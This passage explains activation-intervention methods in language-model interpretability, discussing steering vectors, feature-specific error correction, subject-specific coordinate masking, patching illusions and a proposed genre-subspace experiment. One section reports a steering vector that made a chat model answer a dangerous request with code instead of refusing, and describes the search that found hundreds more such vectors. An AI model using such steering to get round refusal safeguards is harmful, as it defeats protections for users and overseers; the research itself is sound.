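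Three interventions are common. The table applies each to the activation (3, 4), along the direction v = (1, 0).

| Intervention | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a multiple of v, here 5 | (8, 4) |
| Patching | Copies the component along v from another text's activation, here (7, 1) | (7, 4) |
| Removal | Replaces the component along v with its average, here 2 | (2, 4) |

Steering shows that adding a vector along a direction v can cause a behaviour, but the added vector may be larger than any change the model produces itself. Patching copies in a value that the model does produce, though perhaps never alongside the other values in that run. Removing the variation along v shows whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

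All three can create activations that no text would produce. Suppose a model represents eight features in three dimensions, with two active at a time. Its activations then lie on at most 28 planes, one for each pair of features, and most changes move an activation off all of them.

### Hundreds of orthogonal directions with one effect

In 2024, one researcher found more than 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors that made a small chat model write code. The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 2,048 dimensions. The search started from a vector found by MELBO, a method that looks for a vector of fixed length whose addition at one layer changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. Added at layer 8, this vector made the model answer a dangerous request with a Python class instead of a refusal. The researcher then looked for other vectors with the same effect:

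1. Steer with the original vector and record the average activation at layer 16.
2. Adjust a new vector at layer 8 by gradient descent, so that it produces nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After each adjustment, delete any component along the original vector or along vectors found earlier.
4. Keep the result and start again.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before the rest shrank to zero. The vectors usually produced code until almost the 900th, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages. Later vectors mostly produced refusals or ordinary prose. The effect also appeared on other prompts, although the search had used only one prompt.

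The new vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. This suggests that the vectors are adversarial, meaning they exploit a sensitivity the model doesn't normally use. One could check this by measuring whether the model's activations contain these directions when it writes code unprompted.

Another proposal is that the model stores a common feature such as code along many directions, so that it can use whichever one interferes least with the other active features. The researcher doubted that this would take 800 directions. Someone else suggested that each vector makes a different code-related token more likely, and the model then continues writing code.

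The simplest explanation is that every vector contains a little of one "code" direction. If n orthogonal vectors each have a cosine of c with that direction, nc² cannot exceed 1, so for 800 vectors c is at most 0.035. A vector of length 20 would push the activation at most 0.71 along the code direction, about as far as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. These numbers are plausible, but they have an awkward implication that would be easy to test. In 2,048 dimensions, about one random vector in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with any given direction, so about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also produce code.

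The average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal, but averages that the researcher scaled back up produced code. The unscaled average was probably too short to work, since 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 have an average of length 4.5, and single vectors had already failed at length 7. The refusal is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction.

Whichever explanation is right, orthogonal directions need not represent different features. Suppose a later layer reads along (1, 0). Adding either (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), which are orthogonal, raises its reading by 0.71. The two vectors have different effects only on a layer that reads the second coordinate. A cosine near zero between two decoder vectors therefore doesn't prove that they have different functions, just as a large cosine didn't prove interference.

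### Does the model favour particular directions?

The plane that contains a "gender" direction and a "wealth" direction also contains infinitely many other pairs of perpendicular directions, so we can't determine from angles alone whether the model treats gender and wealth differently from mixtures of the two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by measuring how far they could push an activation before later layers responded.

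Earlier experiments had found that real activations sit on a plateau, where small changes have hardly any effect downstream. Theories of superposition may explain why. If a model computes with overlapping features, it has to suppress the weak false readings caused by the overlap while preserving real features. It should then respond more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

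Their main experiment used Gemma 2 9B:

1. Take the activation at layer 2 for the last token of a five-token web text.
2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction by larger and larger angles, keeping its length fixed.
3. Measure how far the activation moves at the second-to-last layer, and take the median over 30 texts.
4. Record the angle at which this movement crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the two maximum responses.
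5. Do the same for mixtures of the two directions.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the crossing angles for the two pure directions. If a mixture crosses the threshold with a component x along the first and y along the second, the researchers fit the number p in

(x/s₁)ᵖ + (y/s₂)ᵖ = 1.

At p = 2 the crossing points form an ellipse, and mixtures cross as easily as pure directions after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. When p is larger, mixtures need a bigger push. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. That factor is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

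At p = 2, the response depends on a d-by-d matrix with at most d principal axes, so it can't favour more directions than there are dimensions. This matters for superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Larger values of p remove the limit.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
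| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 contrastive directions covered properties such as wealth and sentiment, as well as ten natural and nine programming languages. The differences between unrelated texts are the best control because they come from the same kind of averaging and have the uneven variance of real activations. Their p was about 2, so uneven variance alone doesn't explain the contrastive result.

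As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. For contrastive directions, p also stayed above 2 when they tested five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and when they changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of response.

The effect is consistent but small. At the contrastive median of p = 2.30, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure direction. The MELBO interval barely excludes 2. Imperfect directions could explain these modest values. In a small network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. But that network had two layers and an unusual activation function, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact values.

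They also warn that plateaus may be unrelated to error correction. For example, real activations might lie near a curved surface, and later layers might move stray activations back towards it. When they searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. That work is preliminary, but it suggests that p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

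The experiment is evidence that some directions matter to the model in a way that their mixtures don't. If they didn't, the angles between feature directions would reflect a researcher's choice of axes rather than the model. The experiment doesn't test near-orthogonality, because it kept only contrastive pairs with cosines below 0.1 and then made each pair exactly perpendicular. One of the 33 directions contrasts slang with literary language, but none contrasts two genres.

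### Masking single dimensions by subject

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, looked for individual coordinates of the residual stream that matter to a particular exam subject. They set one coordinate at a time, such as entry 334, to zero after every layer and measured accuracy again. They tested 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing the most important coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0%. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 22.0%, which is worse than guessing among four answers. A fall that large looks like a general breakdown, perhaps a failure to give valid answers, rather than lost knowledge of one subject.

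Choosing the worst of 2,304 coordinates and reporting its effect on the same 50 questions exaggerates the damage. Roh and colleagues also ranked coordinates by their average size on 50 other questions per subject, and removing the top one still cost Gemma 11.4 percentage points. They then compared coordinates from a subject's own list with those at the same rank on another subject's list:

| Rank on the list | Fall in accuracy, own subject's list | Fall in accuracy, another subject's list |
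|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |

The comparison shows some specificity, but it leaves out the top two ranks, where the damage is greatest. The paper also gives the 5.2-point fall as the result for rank 2 in another table. The lists of top coordinates overlap heavily. High school biology and high school mathematics share eight of their top ten, and coordinate 334 ranks first in both, as it does in chemistry and computer science. Other shared coordinates respond to words such as "the" or to the exam instructions.

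Entry 334 has a value of about 2,044 on the marker that begins every text, compared with roughly 100 to 325 on the other tokens where it is strongest. Later layers may depend on that large, constant value. Setting the entry to zero also changes every other entry when the model rescales the activation. The damage therefore doesn't show that the model depends on how this entry varies, let alone how it varies within one subject.

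Some coordinates vary more in one subject than in the other, but they vary in both. Coordinate 1046, which responds to numbers and symbols, has a variance of 92 on mathematics questions and 60 on biology questions. Coordinate 2106, which responds to terms such as "ATP", has a variance of 80 on biology questions and 34 on mathematics questions.

The dimensions whose removal does the most damage appear to matter for every subject, while some less damaging ones appear to matter more for one subject. A firmer test would remove entries 1046 and 2106 one at a time and report accuracy on both mathematics and biology each time. Even a clear result would be about topic rather than genre, because every MMLU text is an exam question. Roh and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where domains blur, as in creative writing.

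They also steered Gemma using only the selected coordinates, which raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for steering with all of them. But they used the test results to choose the number of coordinates for each subject. With 100 coordinates for every subject, the gain was 1.5 points, the same as with all of them.

### When patching creates the effect it measures

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change the output as if the direction carried a feature, even when the model doesn't ordinarily use it that way. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

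hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3)

Unit 1 has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is dormant: it is always 0, but changing it would change the output. Only unit 3 carries the signal to the output. Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The output changes because the patch writes part of the difference in unit 1 into unit 2, activating a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

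The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. The sentence breaks off just before the recipient's name, which the model should fill in as "Mary". Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, first in the 3,072 hidden values of layer 8's feed-forward network and then, separately, in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the average preference reversed.

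| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Copying all of the feed-forward network's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying them along one direction weakened it by almost half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. This removal shouldn't matter if the direction carries the name order, because the disconnected part has no effect on its own. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions there are disconnected, so this illusion can arise in many ways. In the residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to the problem.

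Wu and co-authors dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a reply, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. The three-unit network shows why people can disagree about it. Patching unit 3 alone raises the output by 4, and so does patching (0.71, 0.71, 0). Patching the perpendicular direction, (0.71, −0.71, 0), lowers it by 4. We could say that unit 3 carries the signal while the effects of the other two directions cancel, or that (0.71, 0.71, 0) carries it while the effects of unit 3 and (0.71, −0.71, 0) cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in this toy network, but they argue that a similar relabelling in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

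Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a general version of this sum. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. If Δ is the difference between two activations and w is the direction in which the output rises fastest (with a length equal to the rate), then

- patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ
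- patching the most effective single direction changes it by ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), changing the whole activation has an effect of 1, while changing it along a single direction can have an effect of 1.21. With w = (0, 1), the effects are 0 and 0.5, so changing one direction can have an effect even when changing the whole activation has none. The illusion in GPT-2 has this form.

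Researchers often train a direction to make the patched output as convincing as possible, which favours these inflated effects. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained this way just before the output had larger effects than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks. Training the directions to match the total effect of changing the input removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every trained subspace with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. By that standard, even the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a somewhat inflated effect, at 141% against 124% for the whole activation. Feucht and colleagues also trained their arithmetic subspaces on the effects of swaps, so those subspaces need the same comparison.

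### Removing a genre subspace

The strongest genre claim is that a model uses certain dimensions for one genre and not for another. To test it, we could reuse the news reports and short stories from the earlier test for a genre subspace, with the same fitting and test sets. The experiment would run as follows:

1. On the fitting texts, subtract each document's average activation. Find the 20 perpendicular directions that together maximise the variance of news minus the variance of stories. These span the news subspace U. Find a story subspace in the same way.
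2. On the test texts, replace the part of every activation that lies in U with the average for that text's genre. This removes the variation but keeps any fixed offset between genres.
3. Let the later layers run, and record how much prediction loss rises on news and on stories.
4. Repeat with the story subspace and with several hundred random subspaces of 20 dimensions.

The random subspaces must hold as much variance as the fitted one. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 20 uniformly random directions hold only about 0.5% of the variance on average, while the news subspace might hold 12%. Removing the news subspace would probably do more harm for that reason alone. We can match the variances by drawing random vectors weighted towards high-variance directions and adjusting the weighting.

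We also need to match the variance separately for each genre. If the news subspace holds 12% of the variance on news and 8% on stories, removing it takes away more from news by construction. The loss on news should therefore be compared with the loss after removing random subspaces that hold 12% of the news variance, and the loss on stories with random subspaces that hold 8% of the story variance. Here are three possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

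| Outcome | Rise in loss on news | Rise in loss on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random subspaces | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| News subspace, if only news needs it | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| News subspace, if both genres need it | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| News subspace, if only the amount of variance matters | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Removing the story subspace should harm stories more than news. If it also harms news more, predictions on news may simply be more fragile. We should also run the experiment on two topics within the news, as in the earlier test. To test the offset, we could instead move both genres to a shared average along the line between their means.

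Step 1 uses only variances, so it can't select directions for their effect on the loss. This avoids the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. However, the model may rely on low-variance directions, which this method would miss. A small rise in loss would also be hard to interpret, because other parts of the model sometimes compensate when one stops working. A clear difference between genres would therefore be stronger evidence than the lack of one.

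It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment on genres. Roh and colleagues' comparison of subject lists is a partial precedent, but they set single coordinates to zero, used exam subjects rather than genres, and did not match the variance they removed. The experiment by tailcalled kept one text's subspace instead of removing it, and did not measure the effect on other genres.
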